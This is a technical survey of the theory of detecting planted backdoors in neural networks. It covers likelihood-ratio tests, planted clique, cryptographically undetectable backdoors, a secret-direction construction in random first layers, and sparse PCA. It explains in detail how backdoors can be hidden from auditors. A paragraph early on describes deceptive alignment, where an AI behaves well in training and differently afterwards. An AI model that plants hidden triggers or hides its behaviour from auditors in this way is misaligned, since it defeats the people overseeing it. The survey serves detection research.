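# Statistical-computational gaps and the detection of planted behaviours in neural networks

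## Backdoor detection as a statistical test

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted, hidden behaviour. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but on inputs that carry a trigger it does something else, chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. A trigger can be a whole input or a small change to one. Someone who receives the finished network can look for a backdoor by running the network on inputs and watching the outputs, or by reading its weights, the numbers set by training. Theoretical computer scientists have shown that for some kinds of network neither method can succeed in a reasonable time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. In some of these cases the weights do contain a trace of the tampering, which a computer with unlimited time would find. The difference between what can be detected with unlimited computation and what can be detected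 with fast computation is called a statistical-computational gap.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a vendor called Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. Snoogle would struggle to pass off a bad classifier, because the bank can check its accuracy on held-out applications, but this check reveals little about behaviour on rare inputs. Suppose Snoogle has built the classifier so that changing a few bits of a profile, such as the lowest digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval. Snoogle can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, while the classifier still appears to work because the bank's test data contain almost no cleaned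 profiles. Snoogle uses a secret, called the backdoor key, to determine which bits to change.

Ordinary classifiers have a related, unintended weakness. In almost every classifier they examine, researchers find adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small, well-chosen change causes the classifier to mislabel. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from this weakness in two ways. First, for inputs with d coordinates, naturally occurring adversarial changes have a length of around √d, while their planted ones need only about d^ε for some small ε (100 against 2.5 when d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1). Second, anyone may find a natural adversarial example, but only the key's owner can use the backdoor. The second claim needs its own proof, which the 2022 paper does not always give. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*,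 note that in one of the 2022 paper's constructions, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key's owner can.

Training might also produce a hidden behaviour that nobody intended. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later, once it sees clues that training is over. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats those clues as the trigger and the training process as the attacker. Detection should be easier than with a planted backdoor in some respects, because nobody holds a secret key, nobody has deliberately disguised the weights, and the developer can watch the whole of training, although ARC adds that trained networks are already hard to read. But testing whether the weights came from honest training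 would not reveal the behaviour, since that training was honest. The auditor would have to separate honest runs that turned out well from honest runs that turned out badly, with few or no labelled examples of the bad ones.

### The best possible test

Two runs of the same training procedure on the same data rarely produce the same network, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. Honest training therefore gives a probability distribution over weights, the null distribution. Training that inserts a hidden structure gives another, the planted distribution. An auditor holds one set of weights, w, and must judge which distribution it came from. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem this way for attackers who corrupt part of the training data. Cryptographers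 use the same set-up for attackers who control the training.

A test is any rule that reads w and either flags the model or passes it. Its distinguishing advantage is the rate at which it flags planted models minus the rate at which it flags clean ones. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85. A detector that flags every model has an advantage of zero, even though it catches every backdoor, because it also flags every clean model. Pichler and colleagues observed that the reported results for almost all published defences covered only backdoored models. Readers cannot calculate the advantage from such results because they lack the false-alarm rate.

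One test is at least as good as all others. Write p₀(w) for the probability of w under the null distribution and p₁(w) for its probability under the planted one. Flagging w adds p₁(w) to the rate of correct alarms and p₀(w) to the rate of false ones. The auditor should therefore flag exactly those w for which the likelihood ratio p₁(w)/p₀(w) exceeds 1. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents this result under its usual name, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The advantage of the likelihood ratio test equals the total variation distance between the two distributions,

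TV = ½ Σ |p₁(w) − p₀(w)|,

with an integral in place of the sum when the weights are continuous. TV is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap, and no test exceeds it, however long it runs. For an auditor who starts out thinking clean and planted equally likely, the smallest possible error rate is ½ − ½TV.

Suppose a toy network has one weight, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and with mean 0 in clean models and mean 1 in planted ones. The two curves cross at ½, so the best test flags a model when its weight is above ½. This test catches 69% of planted models and wrongly flags 31% of clean ones, an advantage of 0.38. If the network instead has a hundred independent weights, all shifted in the same way, the advantage is practically 1. An auditor who knows how planting shifts the weights can therefore combine many weak signals into a reliable test.

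The test requires both p₀ and p₁, and a real auditor may have neither. Theorists choose networks for which they can write down p₀. The white-box constructions of 2022 use networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn from a known distribution, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes is a natural null hypothesis. Nobody can write down the distribution of a large network's weights after long training. A proof about such networks has to use a reference distribution instead, and its usefulness depends on how closely that distribution matches the true one.

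Pichler and colleagues studied an auditor who knows nothing about the attacker, and so does not know p₁. This auditor sees the training data and knows the clean data distribution exactly, but the detector must work for every clean distribution and every attacker whose poisoned examples differ substantially from it. If a data point can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is some attacker against whom it does no better than random guessing. If a data point can take only finitely many values, the number of training examples required grows roughly as the square root of the number of possible values. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, this square root has more than nine hundred digits. As Pichler and colleagues note, the theorem rules out a universal detector but not detectors that assume something about the attack, and they cite some that work in specific scenarios.

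In cryptographic results, the auditor may know much more, including the attacker's entire method. The auditor then knows both formulas, and only the key is secret. The obstacle is the amount of computation. Since any key might be the one in use, p₁(w) is an average over all possible keys, and their number typically grows exponentially with the length of the key. The likelihood ratio test is still the best test, but computing it directly is infeasible. The question is therefore how much advantage a fast test can get. By convention, a test is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning at most n^c steps for problem size n and some fixed c.

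### Planted clique

A graph problem shows the effect of the time limit most clearly. Under the null distribution, each pair of n vertices is joined by an edge independently with probability 1/2. Under the planted distribution, a graph is generated the same way, then k vertices are chosen at random and every pair among them is joined, forming a clique. The task is to decide whether a given graph has a planted clique.

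Random graphs contain small cliques by chance. A given set of k vertices forms one with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2), and there are fewer than n^k such sets, so the expected number of k-vertex cliques that arise by chance is below n^k · 2^(−k(k−1)/2). This bound approaches zero once k is more than slightly above 2 log₂ n. A clique clearly larger than that almost certainly did not arise by chance, and exhaustive search will find it. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) explains that the search only needs to check sets of about log n vertices, which takes time n^(O(log n)). When k is large, this is much faster than checking every set of k vertices, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial. When k is clearly below 2 log₂ n, no test is reliable, however long it runs.

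The known fast algorithms need a clique whose size is of order √n, and the number of edges at each vertex suggests why. In a clean graph, a vertex has about n/2 edges, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A planted clique of k vertices adds about k/2 edges to each of its members. If k is far below √n, this increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Picking out the vertices with the most edges works when k is some multiple of √(n log n) (reviewed in Kunisky and Mao, 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*). Methods that compute the eigenvalues of the graph's matrix combine the weak evidence from all vertices, so they work for k down to order √n.

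With n = 10,000, 2 log₂ n is about 27 and √n is 100. Each vertex in the clean graph has around 5,000 edges, with a standard deviation of 50. A planted clique of 100 gives each member about 50 extra edges. That is one standard deviation, too little to identify any single member but enough for the pooled methods. A planted clique of 30 gives each member only about 15 extra edges. In principle such a clique is unmistakable, since the expected number of chance cliques with even 27 vertices is below 10⁻²⁵, but an exhaustive search would have to cover about 10⁸⁰ sets of 27 vertices.

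Neither figure is exact. 2 log₂ n is the leading term of a longer formula, and a direct count at n = 10,000 puts the largest chance clique at about 21 vertices. The 100 omits a constant factor, which researchers keep lowering. Kunisky and Mao cite a message-passing algorithm that reaches 0.61√n, and their own reaches 0.33√n in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. With more time the constant falls further. At n = 10,000 those are cliques of 61 and 33, which leaves hardly any gap. The gap concerns how the two sizes grow with n. At n = 1,000,000 they are 40 and about 330, and for cliques of size n^(1/2−ε), with any fixed ε above zero, researchers have found no polynomial-time algorithm in three decades. Theorems of this type about neural networks likewise describe families of ever larger networks, and an auditor cannot conclude from them alone whether one particular network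 is out of reach.

A statistical-computational gap is a range of signal strengths (here, clique sizes) at which some test succeeds but no known polynomial-time test does. Proving that no polynomial-time test exists would also prove P ≠ NP, a major open problem, so researchers state the hardness of planted clique as a conjecture and gather evidence for it.

"Succeeds" also needs a careful definition, because counting edges is always a fast test, though a weak one. A planted clique adds about k²/4 edges. In *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) put the resulting advantage at about k²/(2√π·n) on the usual scale (their own figures are twice as large). For k = 30 and n = 10,000, this is 0.025. They therefore state the conjecture as an upper bound: for k = n^(1/2−α), with α between 0 and ½, no polynomial-time test has an advantage above a fixed constant, 1/8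 on the usual scale. They prove that if the conjecture holds, no fast test does noticeably better than counting edges. An advantage of 0.025 is useless to someone inspecting a single graph, but a cryptographer would still call it a leak. Again assuming the conjecture, Nagda and Raghavendra show that choosing the planted graphs more carefully pushes the advantage of every fast test below any chosen power of 1/n.

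### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues hold backdoors to the cryptographer's standard. Their definition involves three algorithms:

- **Train** is the honest procedure. It receives labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1.
- **Backdoor** has access to the same data distribution and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
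- **Activate** receives an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage in telling h̃ from h. Negligible means that the advantage eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c, where n is a security parameter that the attacker can raise as long as the inputs are large enough to accommodate it. It follows that h̃ is about as accurate as h, since measuring accuracy is a polynomial-time test, and that triggered inputs almost never turn up in ordinary data. Because the definition depends on Train, a backdoored network that is undetectable with respect to one training procedure may be detectable with respect to another.

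The definition has several forms, depending on what the auditor can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the guarantee holds against tests that only submit inputs and observe outputs. It is white-box undetectable if the guarantee holds against tests that read the network's complete description, including its weights. A third, weaker form covers auditors who see only summary statistics such as the average error. White-box undetectability is stronger than black-box because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, an auditor with the weights can do everything an auditor with query access can, and more. A backdoor can be black-box undetectable without being white-box undetectable. For example, one of the 2022 constructions builds a check for a secret digital signature into the network. No fast black-box test detects it, but an auditor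 who examines the network's structure may well find signs of it.

In the paper's white-box constructions, the attacker runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. So even if Snoogle proved to the bank that it had run the agreed code on the agreed data, the bank could not rule out a backdoor unless someone had also vouched for the randomness.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, a property independent of undetectability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. The signature backdoor is non-replicable, but the white-box backdoors are not, because their Activate algorithm adds the key to the input, so anyone who sees one input before and after activation can recover the key.

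### Four tasks for a defender

The discussion so far concerns only deciding whether a given model contains a backdoor. The bank might also try to find the trigger, recognise triggered applications as they come in, or remove any backdoor without learning whether there was one. Some of these tasks can be feasible when others are not.

Wein warns against conflating detection with recovery, and in neural networks each can be possible without the other. The two seem more closely linked in planted clique, where finding a clique of the right size also shows that someone planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues construct networks so close to honest ones in total variation distance that every test, however much computation it uses, has only a small advantage. Exhaustive search would still find the secret, which in their construction lets its holder make pairs of very different inputs that the network maps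 to almost the same output. But honest networks of that design also contain such pairs, so finding one is almost no evidence about who trained the network. With the signature backdoor, an auditor who reads the network may be able to tell that a backdoor is present, but no efficient procedure can find an input that activates it, even with access to every weight.

Recognising a triggered input differs from detecting a backdoored model because the defender can see the trigger. Pichler and colleagues call this "sample" detection, as distinct from model detection, and ARC calls it dynamic rather than static. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the dynamic version because the 2022 results had made the static one look hopeless. In its formal game, an attacker changes a function at one randomly chosen input and almost nowhere else. The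 defender then receives a function and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. A fast defence exists for some classes of function but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for others. With such a defence, a bank could use Snoogle's classifier without knowing whether Snoogle was honest.

A defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen. It gives methods for turning a suspect model into one that behaves essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. These methods don't require trust in the model, but they do require the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as lying close to a linear function of the input. The 2022 paper had already proposed the simpler remedy of adding random noise to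 each input and averaging the model's outputs. Under smoothness assumptions on the true answers, this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level in advance can get around it by using a larger trigger.

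## Backdoors that no test can detect, whatever its running time

An auditor with unlimited computing time may still be unable to detect a backdoor. The auditor may know too little about the attacker to choose a suitable test, which is the basis of the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues. Alternatively, the null and planted distributions may overlap so much that even the likelihood ratio test does little better than random guessing, as with the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues.

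### Detectors that assume nothing about the attacker

In the definition that Pichler and colleagues use, each of T training examples comes from a clean distribution D. An attacker who interferes replaces each example with probability γ, using one from a poisoned distribution Q. Someone then trains a network on the data in the usual way. The detector receives the weights and some fresh clean examples and must decide whether the attacker interfered, with both answers equally likely beforehand. To have an error rate of α, the detector must err with probability at most α for every permitted pair of D and Q. Pichler and colleagues permit only pairs whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, because no detector could separate two nearly identical distributions. In their worked figures β is 0.001.

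Their impossibility theorem applies to an auditor who has the training data and D itself. It also covers auditors who have only the weights, because anyone with the training data could train a network on that data and run a weight-reading detector on the result.

The proof takes D to be uniform over K possible data points. The attacker secretly draws a list of L = βK points at random and takes every poisoned example from the list. An auditor who had the list would need very few examples, since a clean example lands on it only once in a thousand times. Without the list, each poisoned example looks like any other uniform draw, and the only clue is that the same point may turn up twice. As with shared birthdays in a classroom, repeats become likely when T approaches √L. Pichler and colleagues derive the bound

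error rate ≥ ½ · exp(−T² / (L − T)).

With a list of a million points and 100 training examples, the error rate is at least 0.495. If there are infinitely many possible data points, the attacker can make the list as long as necessary, and the bound rises to ½. The bound holds on average over all lists, so it applies even to an auditor who knows that the attacker works from a random list. No amount of computation helps, because the list acts as a key and the data reveal too little of it.

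The theorem leaves room for universal detection when data points can take few values. For a 10% error rate, the bound requires at least ten training examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, but about 100,000 for a table of heart-disease patients and a billion for the Adult census table. For black-and-white pictures of digits it requires 10¹¹⁶. Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result. An auditor who sees the training data can count how often each value occurs and raise the alarm when the frequencies stray too far from D. This test achieves error rate α whenever

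2K · exp(−2Tγ²(1 − β)² / K²) < α.

If there are ten possible values and the attacker poisons a tenth of the examples, about 26,500 examples are enough for a 10% error rate. With a hundred possible values, the formula gives 3.8 million. The guarantee does not cover an auditor who has only the weights, because training may erase the evidence.

The impossibility theorem has two limitations. For images, a uniform D means random static. Photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and the proof does not rule out a detector that only has to work for them. The definition also counts any sufficiently different Q as an attack, even if the trained network does not misbehave.

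A toy example in the paper does include misbehaviour. A detector projects two classes of points in the plane onto one fixed direction and compares the result with the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows that direction shifts half the points and flips their labels in a way that leaves the projection unchanged. This moves the trained classifier's boundary, but the test finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24). Projecting onto the perpendicular direction would have exposed the attack. The attack succeeds because the attacker chooses it after the auditor has fixed the test.

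An auditor who can narrow down the possible attacks can do better. Pichler and colleagues show that if, for every attack under consideration, a program can learn from clean examples to recognise data from outside D, then an auditor who knows neither D nor Q can come as close as desired to the likelihood ratio test.

### A secret direction in a random first layer

The auditor in the work of Bogdanov and colleagues knows the honest training procedure, the attacker's procedure and every weight. The networks have the form

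F(x) = g(Ax).

The input x is a list of n integers from a limited range, such as pixel values. The first layer, A, is a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, and its entries are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Only the rest of the network, g, is trained, in the usual way. Such random matrices are an established tool for compressing data because they roughly preserve the distances between any modest number of points chosen in advance.

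The backdoor key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer picks z at random and then draws each row a of the matrix from the normal distribution, subject to the condition

|a·z| ≤ κ√n

for some very small κ. In an honest matrix, a·z typically has size √n, so κ measures how much planting shrinks it. The change to any one weight is small. Cancelling a·z takes a shift of about 1/√n in each weight, which is 0.01 when n = 10,000, while the weights themselves have a standard deviation of 1.

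Because the layer is linear, A(x + z) = Ax + Az, and Az is almost zero. The rest of the network therefore receives almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and produces almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs a collision. The trainer can make one from any input by adding z, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images by their network outputs. The trainer has less control than Snoogle has over the loan classifier, because adding z cannot turn a refusal into an approval.

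Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength to measure how much the key helps its owner find two distinct inputs with similar outputs. It is the smallest output difference that any fast algorithm can achieve without the key, divided by the largest difference that the owner ever gets. A strength above 1 means that the owner always gets a smaller difference than any fast algorithm can without the key. In the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the corresponding ratio is below 1.

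### Counting solutions

Planting does not produce exactly the normal distribution, even though every row comes from a normal distribution with one condition attached. Call a sign vector a solution for A if it satisfies the condition for all m rows, and let N(A) be the number of solutions. The dishonest procedure can arrive at A through any of its solutions, so a matrix with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to come out, other things being equal. In the notation of null distribution p₀ and planted distribution p₁,

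p₁(A) = p₀(A) · N(A) / E[N],

where E[N] is the average number of solutions for an honest matrix. The likelihood ratio is N(A)/E[N], and the best possible test counts the solutions and flags any matrix with more than the average. Counting them by brute force means checking 2ⁿ vectors, but running time is no obstacle here. The total variation distance is half the average size of the relative deviation of N(A) from its mean. If every honest matrix had the same number of solutions, planting would leave no trace.

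A given sign vector meets the condition for one row with probability φ, which is about 0.8κ for small κ, and so for all m rows with probability φᵐ. The average number of solutions is therefore E[N] = 2ⁿφᵐ. If φ is below 2^(−n/m), this average is below 1, most honest matrices have no solution, and the existence of a solution reveals that the trainer planted one. To avoid this, the trainer sets κ to a constant times 2^(−n/m), with the constant large enough that honest matrices have many solutions.

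A large average does not rule out wide variation. To bound the variation, Bogdanov and colleagues use the second-moment method, which compares E[N²] with E[N]². Their own route goes through a quantity called Rényi divergence, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound of the same order directly:

TV ≤ ½ √(E[N²]/E[N]² − 1).

N² counts pairs of solutions, so its expectation depends on how much one sign vector being a solution raises the chance that another is too. This depends on their overlap ρ, the fraction of positions where they agree minus the fraction where they differ. At ρ = 0 the two events are independent. Otherwise each row raises the chance by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²), and m rows by at most about exp(mρ²/2). Two random sign vectors have an overlap of around 1/√n, which makes this factor about 1 + m/(2n). The factor is far larger for nearly identical vectors, but such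 pairs are too rare to matter as long as E[N] is large. The total variation distance is therefore at most about √(m/n), with an extra logarithmic factor in the full proof. Bogdanov and colleagues remark that the variation comes mainly from nearly perpendicular pairs, which are only weakly correlated but very numerous.

The bound becomes small only when m is much smaller than n. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) analyses the same planting procedure when m is proportional to n and the matrix entries are all +1 or −1. The likelihood ratio is the same, and the paper proves that it converges to a lognormal distribution, provided that m/n stays below the value at which solutions cease to exist. So no test can drive both of its error rates to zero as the matrix grows, although a test may still keep a fixed advantage.

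For normally distributed weights, an auditor can nearly reach the limit just by summing the squares of all the weights. In an honest matrix, this sum has mean mn and standard deviation √(2mn). Planting removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the mean by about 1 per row, or m in total. This is a shift of √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test has an advantage of order √(m/n), so the best test, which uses an exponential count, improves on it by at most a logarithmic factor. With entries of ±1, the sum of squares is always mn, so this test cannot detect planting.

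Looking at the rest of the network doesn't help the auditor, because both trainers produce g from A by the same procedure. Applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot increase the statistical distance between them.

### Hiding against strength

A smaller m makes the key both better hidden and more powerful. The table compares two layers with n = 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors except in the row on the sum-of-squares test.

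| | m = 100 | m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on any test's advantage, √(m/n) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| Leading factor in the strength, 2^(n/m) | 10³⁰ | 10⁶ |
| Strength before losses in later layers, 2^(n/m)/√(nm) | 10²⁷ | 470 |
| Size of a·z in a planted row | 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

With 100 rows, the squared weights of an honest matrix add up to 1,000,000 on average and those of a planted one to 999,900, with a standard deviation of 1,414. A test based on this sum has an advantage of 0.028, so an auditor with one model learns almost nothing from it. But that advantage is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense. Against the 2022 backdoors, the advantage is negligible, though only for fast tests. The difference between a small advantage and a negligible one would matter to an auditor with many models from one vendor. If the vendor had planted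 a fresh key in each of 800 models, the combined sum of squares would be two standard deviations below the honest average, and the test's advantage would be about 0.68.

The 100-row layer also needs very precise weights, because ten thousand numbers of ordinary size have to cancel to about 28 decimal places. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding the weights would leave a·z at around 10⁻¹⁴. Single precision, with about seven digits, would leave it at a few millionths. Bogdanov and colleagues assume as many digits as the construction needs. Rounding would remove most of the theoretical strength, though it would not expose the trainer, since an honest matrix undergoes the same rounding. The 500-row layer needs cancellation to only four decimal places, which single precision can manage, but its strength of 470 leaves little margin for losses in later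 layers.

### What the trainer knows

When κ is a large enough multiple of 2^(−n/m), the number of solutions for an honest matrix grows exponentially with m. Anyone who knew one of them could use it as a key. The dishonest trainer therefore differs from an honest one in knowing a solution, and the weights do not record that knowledge.

The key is valuable because solutions are hard to find. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied how much a fast algorithm can shrink Ax, relative to its typical length, by choosing x after seeing A. For entries of −1, 0 and 1, with n = 10,000 and m = 100, some x makes Ax about 10⁻⁴⁸ times its typical length. Their best algorithm reaches about √(m/n), or 0.1, by reading the matrix one column at a time and picking each entry of x to keep the running total short. They prove that no fast algorithm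 gets far below 1/√n, here 0.01, if standard lattice problems are hard. Between 0.01 and 0.1, they have evidence of hardness only for restricted kinds of algorithm.

These results concern honest matrices, but planting a key does not make the search easier, because the two distributions are close. If a fast algorithm had a noticeable chance of finding a collision in a planted network, it would also have a noticeable chance in an honest one, which contradicts the hardness assumption.

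The trainer can also use the secret honestly, by publishing z to prove having created the model, since nobody else could have found such a vector. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on z and on the all-zero vector and comparing the outputs. The first use reveals the key, but Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the trainer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates knowledge of z without disclosing it and can be repeated as often as needed.

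Customers have a simple countermeasure against this particular backdoor. The first layer does not depend on any data and never changes, so customers can draw A themselves, give it to the vendor and later check that the finished model contains it. The vendor would then face the same search problem as everyone else.

### How restrictive the design is

Most networks do not have a frozen random first layer. If training also updated A, the network would be no easier to tell from an honest one, because the same updates would apply to both. But the backdoor would probably not survive, since an update that moved a·z by even a millionth would undo the cancellation in the 100-row layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other random compressing matrices would work as well as normally distributed ones, but leave the question open.

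The second requirement is that g neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. The limit on stretching keeps the trainer's tiny difference in Ax tiny at the output. The limit on shrinking prevents outsiders from finding easy collisions in later layers. This second limit excludes the common ReLU activation, which turns every negative number into zero, and any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs. It therefore also excludes a yes-or-no classifier such as the bank's, where collisions would mean little anyway because any two approved applicants receive the same output. The construction suits embedding models, which turn an input into a long vector for comparison with others.

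Each layer of g reduces the strength. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of discarding them. At the usual slope of 0.01, each layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100. The 500-row example falls below a strength of 1 after two such layers, whereas the 100-row example still has a strength of about 10⁷ after ten, provided the weight matrices add no distortion of their own.

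The third requirement, that inputs be integers from a limited range, prevents an easy attack. Since A has more columns than rows, anyone can use linear algebra to find nonzero vectors x with Ax = 0. If inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, scaling such a vector to a suitable size would give a perfect collision. If they could be integers of unlimited size, anyone could scale the vector up until rounding its entries no longer mattered. A limited range blocks both methods, but widening it still helps outsiders. If entries can run from −B to B, the best known fast algorithm shrinks Ax by roughly a further factor of B.

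Digital images satisfy this requirement, but they also show a weakness in the idea of a collision. Adding ±1 to every pixel on a scale from 0 to 255 makes no visible difference, and a good network should give nearly the same output anyway. The trainer has to add a multiple of z to make a visible change, and the first layer suppresses that multiple almost as well. The result is the original picture with added noise that barely changes the network's output. It is an open question whether a trainer could plant more useful forms of control with the same statistical guarantee.

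### The experiments plant deeper than the theorem allows

Bogdanov and colleagues built an embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Its frozen first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for purely linear models, so the architectural constraints did not prevent useful learning. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when the researchers made the pictures greyer to leave room for adding a multiple of z. In their illustration, an ankle boot's embedding is much closer to that of its altered copy than to that of another boot.

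At this size the theorem gives no useful guarantee. With n/m at about 3, the factor 2^(n/m) is only 8, and dividing by √(nm) brings the guaranteed strength far below 1. The other term, √(m/n), is 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the actual total variation distance for the model.

A second set of experiments tested how hard the key is to find in a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30. Three fast algorithms searched for vectors that A shrinks strongly. One took the shortest column of A, and the other two came from the 2025 paper. The planted vector gave an Az two to four hundred million times shorter than their best result. But the theorem guarantees that a key is hidden only if κ is at least about 2^(−n/m), which is 0.001, 0.03 and 0.1 for the three sizes, and the experiments used a κ of a billionth or less. A matrix without a planted key almost never has a solution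 when κ is that small, so exhaustive search would identify the planted matrices with near certainty.

The experiments checked a planted matrix with 30 rows for signs of tampering, using a standard test of whether the numbers in each row follow a normal distribution, and found none. The test measures the shape of the distribution but not its scale, so it could not have detected the missing sum of squares, which gives an advantage of about 0.15 at this size.

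Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the two distributions are no longer statistically close at such small κ, but suggest that fast tests may still be unable to separate them. Making κ smaller hardly helps the sum-of-squares test, which already registers the loss of the whole component along z. It does eventually help LLL, a fast algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, but in trials with n up to 50 and n/m fixed at 10/3, LLL failed to find the key as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). For n = 50 and m = 15, exhaustive search becomes decisive once κ is well below 0.1, while LLL still fails at 0.00001. There may be a statistical-computational gap between those values, but this has not yet been proved.

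## A hidden sparse direction in a layer's weights

Bogdanov and colleagues hide a direction along which a layer's weights have almost no variance. In another backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022, the trainer instead adds variance along a secret direction that involves only a few of the layer's inputs. Detecting this added variance is a case of sparse PCA, which statisticians have studied since the early 2000s. They know fairly well how strong the added variance must be for each of several tests to find it, so we can check whether the backdoor's stated parameters hide it from those tests.

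Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which a set of data points varies most. Here the data points are the rows of a weight matrix. The layer has d inputs and m neurons, and each row g lists the weights of one neuron, one per input. An honest trainer draws every row from N(0, I), which means d independent standard normal numbers. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector v of length 1 with only k nonzero entries, each +1/√k or −1/√k, and then draws every row from

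N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

One way to do this is to add √θ·u·v to an honest row, where u is a fresh standard normal number for each row. The product g·v then has variance 1 + θ instead of 1, while the variance in directions perpendicular to v stays 1. Statisticians call the extra variance a spike, and θ is its strength. The auditor knows d, m, k and θ, but not v.

### What each test needs

The simplest test checks each input separately. Since the spike is spread over k inputs, the weights on each of them have variance 1 + θ/k. The auditor estimates an input's variance by averaging the squares of its m weights. For an untouched input, the estimate is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/m). Among d untouched inputs, the highest estimate will be about 1 + 2√(log d/m) by chance, where log is the natural logarithm. The test can therefore detect the spike once θ is above roughly 2k√(log d/m).

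With unlimited time, the auditor can try every possible support of v, meaning every set of k inputs where v might be nonzero. For each set, the auditor finds the largest variance of the rows in any direction that uses only those inputs. The true support gives at least about 1 + θ. Wrong supports can also give high values by chance, because there are up to (ed/k)^k of them, but the excess is only of order √(k log(ed/k)/m). Berthet and Rigollet (2012), in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, proved that the search succeeds when θ is above a level of this order, and that no test is reliable below a similar level, with log(d/k²) in place of log(d/k). The two levels agree up to constants when k is clearly smaller than √d.

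Ignoring logarithms, the fast test needs √k times the strength that the search needs. A more sophisticated fast test does not remove this factor. In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) analysed a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that approximates the search in polynomial time. The detection level they proved for it is again of order k√(log d/m).

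The auditor can also ignore sparsity and compute the largest sample variance in any direction, which is the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, the d-by-d table of estimated variances and covariances of the weights. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) reviews the exact result for large matrices with a fixed ratio d/m. In an honest layer, the top eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(d/m))², which is 4 when d = m. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but with so many directions, some will look highly variable by chance. If θ is at most √(d/m), a spike leaves this limit unchanged. If θ is larger, the limit rises to (1 + θ)(1 + d/(mθ)), and the auditor can detect the spike.

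Covariance thresholding uses the covariances between different inputs as well as their variances. Any two inputs in the support have a covariance of ±θ/k, while the estimate for any other pair is noise with a standard deviation of 1/√m. The auditor sets every small entry in the table of estimated covariances to zero and computes the top eigenvector of what remains. *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (2013) illustrates this with θ = 1, k at most √m/10 and a cut-off of 5/√m. A noise entry then survives only if it is at least five standard deviations from zero, and a signal entry is removed only if noise moves it at least that far towards zero.

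A larger k requires a lower cut-off, which leaves much of the noise in place. Deshpande and Montanari (2013), in *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding*, proved that the method still finds the support despite this noise when k is at most a constant times √m and d is of the same order as m. Using coordinate variances works only for k up to a constant times √(m/log d). For d = m = 10,000, these two limits are 100 and 33, ignoring the constants. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) still describes covariance thresholding as the best known polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

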